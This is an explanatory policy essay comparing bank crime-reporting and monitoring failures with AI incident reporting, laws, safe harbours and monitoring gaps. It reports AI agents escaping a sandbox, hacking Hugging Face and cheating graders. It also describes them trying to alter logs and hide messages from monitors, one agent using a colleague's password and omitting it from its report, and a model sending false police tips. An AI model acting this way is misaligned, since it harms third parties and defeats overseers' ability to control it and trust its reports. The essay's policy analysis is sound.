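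AI developers get feedback mostly from the people they block. Anthropic asks users to report mistakes and uses their reports to narrow its classifiers. These reports are valuable but one-sided, because a biologist whose work keeps getting blocked will complain, while someone who obtains dangerous instructions will stay quiet. A developer that relied on complaints alone would keep loosening its safeguards. Before releasing a narrower classifier, developers should also check that it still stops known attacks, as Anthropic did when it revised Fable 5's biology safeguards.

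## Reporting suspicions and incidents to an authority

A bank must tell the authorities when it has reason to suspect a crime, even without proof. An AI developer usually has to report only after its model has contributed to serious harm or done one of a few narrowly defined things.

In an incident report, a developer tells an authority or the public about a harmful or unauthorised event involving its own model. The report is evidence of the developer's own failure, so the developer has more reason to delay it or leave things out than a bank filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), which describes what a customer did and does the bank little harm. Developers can also report their users to the police, which raises separate questions about privacy.

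### What the laws require

The table compares the American rule for banks with the main AI rules. Between them, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) and Sidhu and colleagues describe most of the AI rules. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

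| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rules | Reason to suspect a crime | 30 days, or 60 if the bank has no suspect | FinCEN |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | A national regulator |
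| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same kinds of harm | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, otherwise as in Article 73 | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
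| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office |

California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.
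- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

Only the last of these can apply before harm occurs. The agent described earlier, which used a colleague's password overnight and left this out of its report, may have deceived its developer. But copying one set of data hardly makes a catastrophe more likely, so the company probably wouldn't have to tell the state. If a bank employee did something similar, the bank might well have to report it, because regulators require banks to report crimes by insiders whatever the amount.

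California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research group GovAI. Fischer and Presta find that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met that threshold. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition. Illinois's law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has essentially the same definition and a 72-hour deadline. The shorter deadlines will make little difference if almost no incidents meet the definition.

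California's deadlines also run from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that rarely searches its logs could meet every deadline and still report incidents months after they happen. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found the tip in late September, and the police learned of the incident in early October. Hoefer notes that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months. A deadline that starts at discovery would hardly have shortened that delay, because nearly all of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

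A bank must also hide a SAR from the customer it concerns, whereas the AI laws mainly keep reports from outsiders. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the EU Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential. Developers in both places may still publish their own accounts.

### The first disputes in Europe

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases.

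OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the information insufficient. Whether OpenAI had to notify it is uncertain. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and caused no serious damage to property, so it arguably was not a "serious incident". Under the European Commission's guidance, the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future cases may not be.

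The uncertainty has already affected another case. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. That may be enough when an incident is already public. But if only the developer knows about an incident, a vague threshold lets it decide in its own favour, and nobody else can check the decision.

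A bank faces less of this problem because it only has to decide whether it has reason to suspect a crime, not how serious the suspected crime was. This low threshold also leads to many weak reports.

### Washington's demand for disclosure

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that, as of September 2026, no federal law generally required AI developers to report dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Under older laws, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. Neither requirement applies when a model tries and fails to disable its monitor during a test.

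On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications its model had submitted. The next day, news broke that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was requiring AI companies to disclose such incidents and repair the damage. The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement mentioned no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

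The task force's leaders soon warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At that meeting, the task force was given until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was also assigned to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

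A company that ignored the demand would not clearly have broken a law. It would still be taking a risk, because the government has other ways to apply pressure, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June. But such pressure is hard to predict, and it gives engineers no way to judge whether an agent's odd behavior is reportable.

Guidance published on October 16 comes closer to answering that. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes from the federal standards institute, an intelligence agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, and it defines two terms:

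- A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.
- A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Under these definitions, the overnight agent that used a stolen password caused a control incident. If the password had failed, the attempt might have been a near miss. The visa applications also look like a control incident, as Hoefer observes, although they would probably not meet California's definition.

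The guidance doesn't count an agent's actions as a control incident if an attacker directed them, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. This distinction is useful for finding causes, since an agent that obeys an attacker needs a different fix from one that breaks rules by itself. It is less useful for deciding whom to tell on the first day, when the developer may not know whether an attacker was involved.

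The agencies also ask developers to give outsiders a way to report problems to them, hold drills, and score the severity of incidents and near misses. The last three practices apply after the immediate danger has passed and ask developers to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to all three agencies. It also asks companies to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, analyse the underlying causes and strengthen controls before restarting an agent.

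This is a better trigger than the ones in the state laws because it depends on what the agent did rather than how much damage happened to follow, but no one is required to use it.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI observes that the public learned of recent AI incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and the developers' own disclosures. It makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

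1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations when an incident or near miss is serious enough.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to the company responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly.
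7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

The second recommendation addresses an obvious gap, because the visa applications, the false police tip and the Hugging Face break-in all happened during tests. The third would change practice in Europe, where a developer that reports an incident does not have to let outsiders investigate it. The fourth would help a company that discovers an AI agent in its network and does not know whose it is. The proposals on near misses and safe harbours are harder to judge, because each could have serious drawbacks.

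### Should developers have to report near misses?

Suppose agents share a fault that leads them to send messages to real people during practice exercises. One message in 50 does harm, and recipients ignore the rest. If developers report only harm, the authority won't learn of the fault until someone has been harmed, which will take about 50 messages on average.

Now suppose developers also report one in five of the harmless messages. Each message then has a 2 percent chance of doing harm and a 19.6 percent chance of leading to a near-miss report. The chance that a near-miss report comes first is:

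0.196 / (0.196 + 0.02) ≈ 0.91

In about nine cases out of ten, the authority would learn of the fault before it hurt anyone. Even if developers reported only one harmless message in 20, the authority would learn in time in about 71 percent of cases. Near-miss reporting can therefore be useful even when most near misses go unreported, provided somebody reads the reports and acts on them.

Reporting works less well for faults that rarely produce warning signs. If a model behaves perfectly until it gets one opportunity to do something disastrous, there may be no near misses to report.

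The usual objection to reporting near misses is that there would be too many reports. An agent that tries to access something off-limits and moves on when blocked has arguably created a foreseeable risk, and agents do this constantly. If ten developers each reported 1,000 near misses a year, and an official spent two hours on each report, the work would occupy about 12 people, which is a small office by the standards of bank regulation. But a badly drafted definition could multiply the number of reports by 100 and make the important cases hard to find.

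Sidhu and colleagues say that no one has settled how to tell an incident from a near miss, or when repeated failures count as one event. A law could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring prompt reports only for near misses in which an agent got past a security control or acted outside the company. Developers could send counts and short descriptions of other near misses every three months.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. It lists several uses for incident reports, including discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating the cost of insurance. Successful safeguards are especially hard to study from accident reports alone, because these usually show only that safeguards failed. A near-miss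 report can show that a safeguard stopped an agent.

### Safe harbour and the fear of lawsuits

In a good incident report, a company explains what failed, when it found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible.

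Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Reporting it would lead to about $8 million in fines and lawsuits. If the company stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that the story comes out anyway, and the cost would then be $50 million. The expected cost of silence is:

0.10 × $50 million = $5 million

If reporting an incident costs a company $8 million and staying silent costs $5 million on average, silence is cheaper by $3 million. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $3 million would make reporting cheaper than silence. Doubling the chance of discovery would too, because it would raise the average cost of silence to $10 million. Outside auditors could help make discovery more likely. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House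 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The banking safe harbour is a poor guide for AI incident reporting. It protects a bank from a customer who sues over a report, but it doesn't excuse the bank for laundering money itself. An AI developer wants much broader protection, covering the consequences of its own model's behaviour. If reporting an incident removed all liability for it, a careless developer whose model broke into other companies' systems could file a prompt report and leave the victims to pay for the repairs.

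In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish them. If a pilot files within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect people who report near misses, where nobody needs compensation, and offer less protection once somebody has been harmed.

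A law could also protect the report without protecting the records behind it. Courts can't order a bank to hand over a SAR, but they can still obtain the underlying account statements. Similarly, a court could refuse to admit a developer's frank analysis as evidence but give the plaintiff access to the agent's logs. The plaintiff would lose a convenient summary but could still prove the case. This works only if the developer has kept the logs, so GovAI's recommendation about preserving data matters here too.

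The US government has begun a rough trial of safe harbour. On November 12, 2026, officials from the White House task force urged federal agencies to encourage companies to report critical incidents by limiting their regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) bases this account on an unnamed official because the meeting was not public. The advice reversed the task force's approach from a month earlier, when it had threatened companies with consequences.

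A developer's lawyer would probably find this only slightly reassuring. The recommendation leaves each agency to decide what to do, and limits on federal regulators wouldn't stop private lawsuits or action by the states. It may also be hard to tell whether the trial works. If reports increase in 2027, the cause could be the lighter liability, the October threats or more misbehaving agents.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours if reporting becomes part of a regulatory regime. For a scheme based on voluntary commitments, it suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. This gives a company a reason to keep reporting after its initial goodwill fades. However, somebody would have to judge whether a developer had acted in good faith, which is difficult when the offence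 is failing to report something.

### Reporting users: the Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that some employees had wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided against it because it didn't think the account met its standard for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It gave the police the information only after the shooting.

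Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its standard more flexible. A user would no longer have to discuss a target, a method and a time before the company would consider contacting the police. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new approach. It also set up a direct contact with the national police. Because the attacker had opened a second account, it promised to get better at spotting banned users who return. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

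The standard that banks follow would probably have led to a report in June 2025. Banks don't have to show that a crime is imminent before reporting, and several OpenAI employees were worried enough to argue for calling the police. It is much less certain that a report would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report about the ChatGPT conversations might have changed how they saw those visits, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

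OpenAI's original standard was meant to limit mistaken reports to the police. People write violent fiction, describe frightening thoughts and say things in anger that they don't mean. If a chatbot company called the police about all of them, some would face armed officers over a short story, and others would stop telling anyone what they were thinking. Police respond immediately to a call about a planned shooting, even a mistaken one, while a mistaken SAR usually sits in a database.

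A more graduated system might help. A company could call the police when danger seems imminent, and send less urgent concerns to trained specialists who can check for other warning signs before deciding whether officers should visit. But the specialists would need access to sensitive records about people who may have done nothing wrong, and somebody would have to limit how they could use those records.

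### Can the US government require reports about users?

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act already lets an American developer disclose a user's messages when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto (2025) notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that developers have no clear duty to do so.

A law creating such a duty would raise a question under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches its users' data for its own reasons. But if the government orders the company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent.

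Congress requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. Federal appeals courts have upheld this arrangement. In *United States v. Rosenow*, one of them explained that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A law requiring AI companies to report dangerous users they happened to find could probably rely on the same distinction.

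A company can avoid filing reports under such a law by not looking for dangerous users. It could scan fewer conversations, or build a product that runs entirely on the user's own device. A company that finds 100 dangerous users would have to file 100 reports and answer questions about each one, while a competitor that never looks would file none, so the law would penalise the more careful company.

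Banks can't escape in this way, because the law requires them to monitor accounts as well as report suspicions. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act, partly because the act covered specific kinds of transactions, served legitimate law enforcement goals and did not let the government see bank records without legal process. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the court held that people generally can't expect privacy in information they have voluntarily given to their bank.

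Congress might not be able to treat chatbots like bank accounts. The 1974 ruling came 18 years before Congress introduced the suspicious activity report, so it did not concern a duty to report suspicions. Courts have also become more protective of digital information since then. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that emails deserve more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to records of where a person's mobile phone has been, even though the phone company holds them.

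After *Carpenter*, courts have considered how revealing the information is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether people can avoid creating it. A list of payments may show that someone sees a therapist, while a year of chatbot conversations may contain what that person would have told the therapist. De Mello Barreto considers the third factor the weakest argument for protection, since people still choose to type their questions, but expects it to grow stronger as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

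He suggests limits that might make mandatory monitoring easier to defend. Automated systems would look only for attempts at a few catastrophic acts, such as building a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. Companies could not send conversations to the government in bulk, and they would delete what they collected after a set period unless a court ordered otherwise. The police could not use the information to pursue lesser crimes.

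These limits seem sensible, but a law that followed them would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who wasn't planning anything on that scale. Widening the law to include ordinary violence would cover far more conversations and strengthen the constitutional objection. For ordinary violence, a duty to report what the company has already found is easier to defend than a duty to search everything.

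Most incident reports don't raise this privacy problem. When an agent submits a visa application during a test, for example, the developer can describe what happened without revealing any customer's conversation. Lawmakers can therefore require reports about models without first settling how much privacy users deserve.

### Who would receive the reports

An OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI took a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta describe. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A bank, by contrast, knows which national body receives its reports.

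Several bodies could do part of a financial intelligence unit's job for AI, but none yet does all of it.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports that state law requires and, from 2027, must publish a yearly summary that doesn't name companies. It may have little to summarise because the state defines incidents narrowly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law, argues that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that early decisions, including how officials sort that information, will shape the system for years. New York's DIGIT office will monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the New York law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file. They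 also want reports from the companies that deploy AI, because the developer of an open-weight model often can't see what happens to it.

The federal agencies behind the October guidance have technical staff who could recognise patterns. But companies may hesitate to confide in officials if they think politics will affect what happens next. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which co-wrote the guidance, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The request has raised concerns about the centre's independence. The system Michael is building would add a Pentagon official as a recipient. A developer could end up reporting one incident to California, New York, Brussels and several offices in Washington, each with its own definitions.

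Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how this arrangement is implemented and used. Companies may speak more freely to each other than to a regulator, and they can act on a technical warning within hours. But victims and the public are not represented in the forum, and members have little reason to publish a pattern of problems that would embarrass them all.

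One body could receive the reports and another could punish violations, as in American aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as a central design question. A body without enforcement powers would probably hear about more near misses. But it would need a rule for referring the worst cases to the enforcer, since the public would not accept officials keeping a deadly failure to themselves.

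There are so few AI developers that it is difficult to keep the source of a report anonymous. FinCEN receives millions of suspicious activity reports a year, so it can describe a check fraud without revealing which bank reported it. If an AI authority announced that a leading developer's coding agent had escaped from a test in October, journalists might identify the company within hours. The authority could wait to publish until it had several similar cases, but other developers need the warning early. The authority could send them a confidential technical notice within days and publish a fuller account later.

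The notice would have to be specific enough for developers to act on. After the visa applications, for example, an authority could tell every developer to check what its agents do when a practice website fails to load. But an authority can't send a warning until the developer has found the problem, and Anthropic noticed the May application only after its model had submitted all the others.

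## How monitoring has failed in banks and AI companies

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had monitoring software, investigators and a legal duty to report suspicious customers, but for years most of its customers' transactions never passed through the software. OpenAI had a similar gap in July 2026. It was monitoring the written reasoning of its internal coding agents but not of the agents in a research test, and the test agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face.

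### Activity that nobody monitored

TD Bank installed its monitoring system in 2008 with the supplier's standard rules and did not consider whether they suited its own products. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the system left out most checks, about half of funds transfers, and 98 percent of domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that carries wages, bill payments and some payments from apps such as Venmo.

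From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank did not monitor 92 percent of its transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, according to *TD Bank Pled Guilty*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the 92 percent as a share of transaction volume. If volume means dollar value, the bank monitored only about $1.6 trillion out of $19.9 trillion.

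Even perfect rules could then have caught only 8 percent of the suspicious money, assuming criminals had spread it evenly. The share may well have been lower, since criminals were targeting TD, as the bank's own investigators knew, partly because its policies differed from other banks'. FinCEN found that the bank had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The true figure could be higher, since nobody had screened most of the activity at the time.

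In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and FinCEN fined it $1.3 billion. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

Some employees noticed the gap early and proposed a rule for domestic ACH transfers in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. When a regulator later found the gap, the bank replied that it had always rated these transfers as low risk. But it could not find any record of that decision, and in 2017 it had rated the group of products that included these transfers as high risk.

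The OpenAI test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the models as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online.

They reached the internet on July 8 and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions. Between July 11 and 13 they used exposed login details and software flaws to take control of parts of the company's live systems, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

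Most of the harm came from a research prototype model that OpenAI never intended to release. A check before release could not have prevented the harm, because it happened during testing.

OpenAI had monitored its models' chain of thought for some time, but had focused on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research like this. When it later ran its current monitor on records of the incident, the monitor raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

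This is good evidence that wider coverage would have helped. The agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's automated graders, so a monitor that read it had plenty of evidence. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the comparison, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. It also doesn't show that staff would have stopped the test in time, since they had received an alert about the same series of tests in June and let the agents continue.

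OpenAI's monitoring gap is easier to excuse than TD Bank's. OpenAI had other controls on the test, including limits on network access, and found the gap within weeks of the breach. TD Bank had no comparable protection for domestic ACH transfers and knew for more than a decade that it wasn't monitoring them.

### Monitoring that worked only on paper

A bank's monitoring system can also give the wrong result because the data about a transaction are wrong. In 2021 the British bank NatWest pleaded guilty to failing to monitor a jewellery business that had deposited about £365 million, including about £264 million in cash. NatWest's system had recorded some of the cash as cheques. Banks consider cheques less risky than cash, so the mistake made the deposits look safer than they were.

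In 2018 Australia's Commonwealth Bank agreed to pay A$700 million for a range of failures, including more than 53,000 late reports of large cash deposits made at machines. A coding error had stopped the bank's software from producing most of the reports, and the bank took about three years to notice.

At TD Bank, the staff who reviewed the monitoring system's coverage were working from wrong information. A 2017 review correctly found that the bank did not actively monitor domestic ACH transfers. Later reviews recorded ACH as covered, although the system covered only international ACH transfers, a small part of the total. The mistake went uncorrected until 2024 because the bank never tested which types of transaction the system was picking up.

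In 2020 TD Bank added payments made through Zelle, a service for sending money to other people, to monitoring rules designed for wire transfers. One rule raised an alert when a personal account received at least $10,000 within five business days. But Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a single sender would have had to send the full 30-day limit within five business days to trigger the alert.

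The bank handled about 300 million Zelle payments between 2017 and 2023, or roughly 3.7 million a month. It expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. Yet it cited them to a regulator several times as examples of how it monitored Zelle, without mentioning the thresholds.

False or missing records are a risk for AI monitoring too, especially if the model can alter the records. OpenAI found that models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to change their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the test's automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. This is reassuring about OpenAI's logs, but the company may have missed other attempts.

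Records can also be overlooked without any tampering, as happened in Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models.

### Alerts limited to what staff could handle

A bank that sets its alert thresholds to suit its staffing can make its monitoring look efficient while it misses many crimes. US prosecutors, who reached a settlement with U.S. Bank in 2018, said that for years the bank had capped the number of alerts its software could raise, based largely on how many its staff could review.

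The bank had also been sampling transactions just below its thresholds, the kind of test described earlier. In November 2011, its staff found that between 30 and 80 percent of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). If the thresholds had been set correctly, almost none would have. The bank stopped the sampling when it could have lowered the thresholds and hired more investigators.

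TD Bank restricted its alerts more indirectly. In 2018 its internal auditors found that the monitoring rules did not cover every country the bank considered high-risk. Managers then approved only changes that would not increase false positives. Staff could remove a country that had become safer from the list but couldn't add one that had become more dangerous. A later review of the cash machine rules found that adding all the high-risk countries would increase monthly alerts by more than 250 percent.

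The size of the increase shows how many withdrawals in high-risk countries the bank was leaving out, though many of the extra alerts would have been for harmless withdrawals, and no bank can investigate everything. In October 2020, staff also asked for new rules to detect terrorist financing through Zelle. The bank took more than a year to analyse the request, and managers then said developing any rule that wasn't absolutely required was "regrettable spend".

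The alerts that did get through often waited for review. In 2018 TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and staff were handling fewer than 60 percent within the bank's own time limits. The following year, a senior executive questioned whether the programme had enough resources. The head of anti-money-laundering work replied partly by suggesting that investigators could do less thorough reviews.

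Clearing that backlog created another one. Investigators working through the alerts found more customers whose accounts the bank should close, but until about the summer of 2019 only one person reviewed requests to close personal accounts. The bank's alerts and investigators had correctly identified these customers, and the bank had decided to drop them. But between 2018 and 2021, their accounts received more than $5 billion while awaiting closure, an average of over $250,000 each.

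In 2023 the bank compared its old monitoring system with its planned replacement and estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to deal with the new system's alerts. Executives saw at least four presentations about the difference over the next six months but did not tell regulators or add temporary controls.

AI models can review alerts far faster than people can, so a backlog of this kind is less likely at an AI company. But people still have to confirm the serious alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues expect that it may become harder to keep monitors sensitive without overwhelming those people.

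### Warnings that people dismissed

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. On May 26, 2026, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging notes with other agents through an internal service meant for distributing software. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the software service to pass messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

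The agents' heavy use of the service took it offline on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI admits that its incident response leaders did not realize at the time how significant the agents' messages were, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

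The on-call staff's advice on June 27 is easier to understand given that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert about hacking during a run can look like proof that the test is working. The responders correctly explained the alert, which may have made it seem less urgent. But the agents were supposed to attack the test's targets, not OpenAI's own network, so knowing who was responsible did not make the activity acceptable.

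TD Bank had a comparable warning in its own regular reports on the customers who moved the most cash. In 2020 the reports included a supposed clothing company in the New York area that was moving between $8 million and $20 million in cash every quarter, even during the pandemic, when sales fell at many cash-based businesses. An analyst drew attention to the company, but the officer in charge of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme asked only for the report to be produced quarterly instead of monthly. Prosecutors later charged a man connected with the company over his part in a money-moving conspiracy.

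Nobody at the bank had to confirm that they had read the reports or explain why a customer on the list was harmless. The bank could therefore point to the list as a safeguard even though nobody used it to stop anything.

In December 2013, Howard Wilkinson, a manager at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, warned senior staff about suspicious foreign customers at the branch. The bank took about two more years to close that part of the business. From 2007 to 2015, around €200 billion passed through the accounts of the branch's foreign customers, and the bank later concluded that a large part of it was suspicious.

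In these cases, someone had already noticed the problem and told a person who could act on it, so more alerts would not have helped much. The failure came when that person had to choose between interrupting valuable work and accepting a reassuring explanation.

### Problems found months later

An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a homicide tip it had invented at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026. According to the police department's account in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, nine days after that.

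Only the spam flag kept the tip from investigators, and Anthropic's monitoring did nothing to limit the harm. If the tip had reached a detective, Anthropic would have been too late to prevent a wasted search or the questioning of an innocent person.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic described other late discoveries in the same disclosure as the tip. Models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data available only for a fee.

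Some delays at TD Bank lasted much longer. One customer, supposedly a heating and air-conditioning company, had told the bank to expect annual sales of no more than $500,000. Between July 2023 and April 2024, more than $3.5 million passed through its accounts. The company also bought hundreds of airline tickets to countries the bank considered high-risk, and paid for hundreds of visa services. These were signs of possible human trafficking, but the bank filed a report only after law enforcement contacted it.

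The bank had collected exactly the information it needed when it accepted this customer, but it never questioned the mismatch.

In another case, from 2018 to 2023, the bank processed more than 3,000 transactions worth over $300 million for a fraudulent investment scheme. It began reporting them in 2021, after a law enforcement inquiry, but those reports covered only about 1 percent of the suspicious activity. It reported nearly all the rest in 2024. Customers had made almost half of the transactions by check, and the bank was not properly monitoring checks.

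Late detection does extra harm when an AI model is still in training. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed records of the training runs that had produced the main model involved. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common over the course of training. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score.

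The high score made similar behaviour more likely in future. If a developer misses cheating during training, the model can end up cheating more often in situations that have little to do with the original exercise. A bank that misses a crime may encourage the criminal to return, but it doesn't train its other customers to commit the same crime.

### What people noticed before the monitors did

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI did, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by agents in OpenAI's systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in. The companies connected the two events on July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had stored and learned that Hugging Face had already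 replaced some of those login details.

This was nine days after the breach began. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, it might have taken much longer.

People also find many less dramatic failures. They reported 38.3 percent of incidents in the study of generative AI cloud services mentioned earlier, and monitors detected the remaining 62 percent. The monitors' true detection rate could be lower, because the total leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. It could also be higher if people sometimes reported a problem shortly before a monitor would have.

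Sidhu and colleagues see the finding as a sign of widespread gaps in automated coverage. They add that developers may be unable to detect some incidents, particularly when many people are each harmed slightly. For example, if a model gives 10,000 people slightly bad advice about their pensions, each conversation could look reasonable, and the developer might first learn of the problem from a newspaper.

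In one of TD Bank's worst cases, an employee was the first to notice something odd about a group of customers and reported it on an internal form. In May 2021, the investigator who followed up found signs of human trafficking, including payments through Zelle and similar services. No automated alert had flagged the activity, some of which was already months old.

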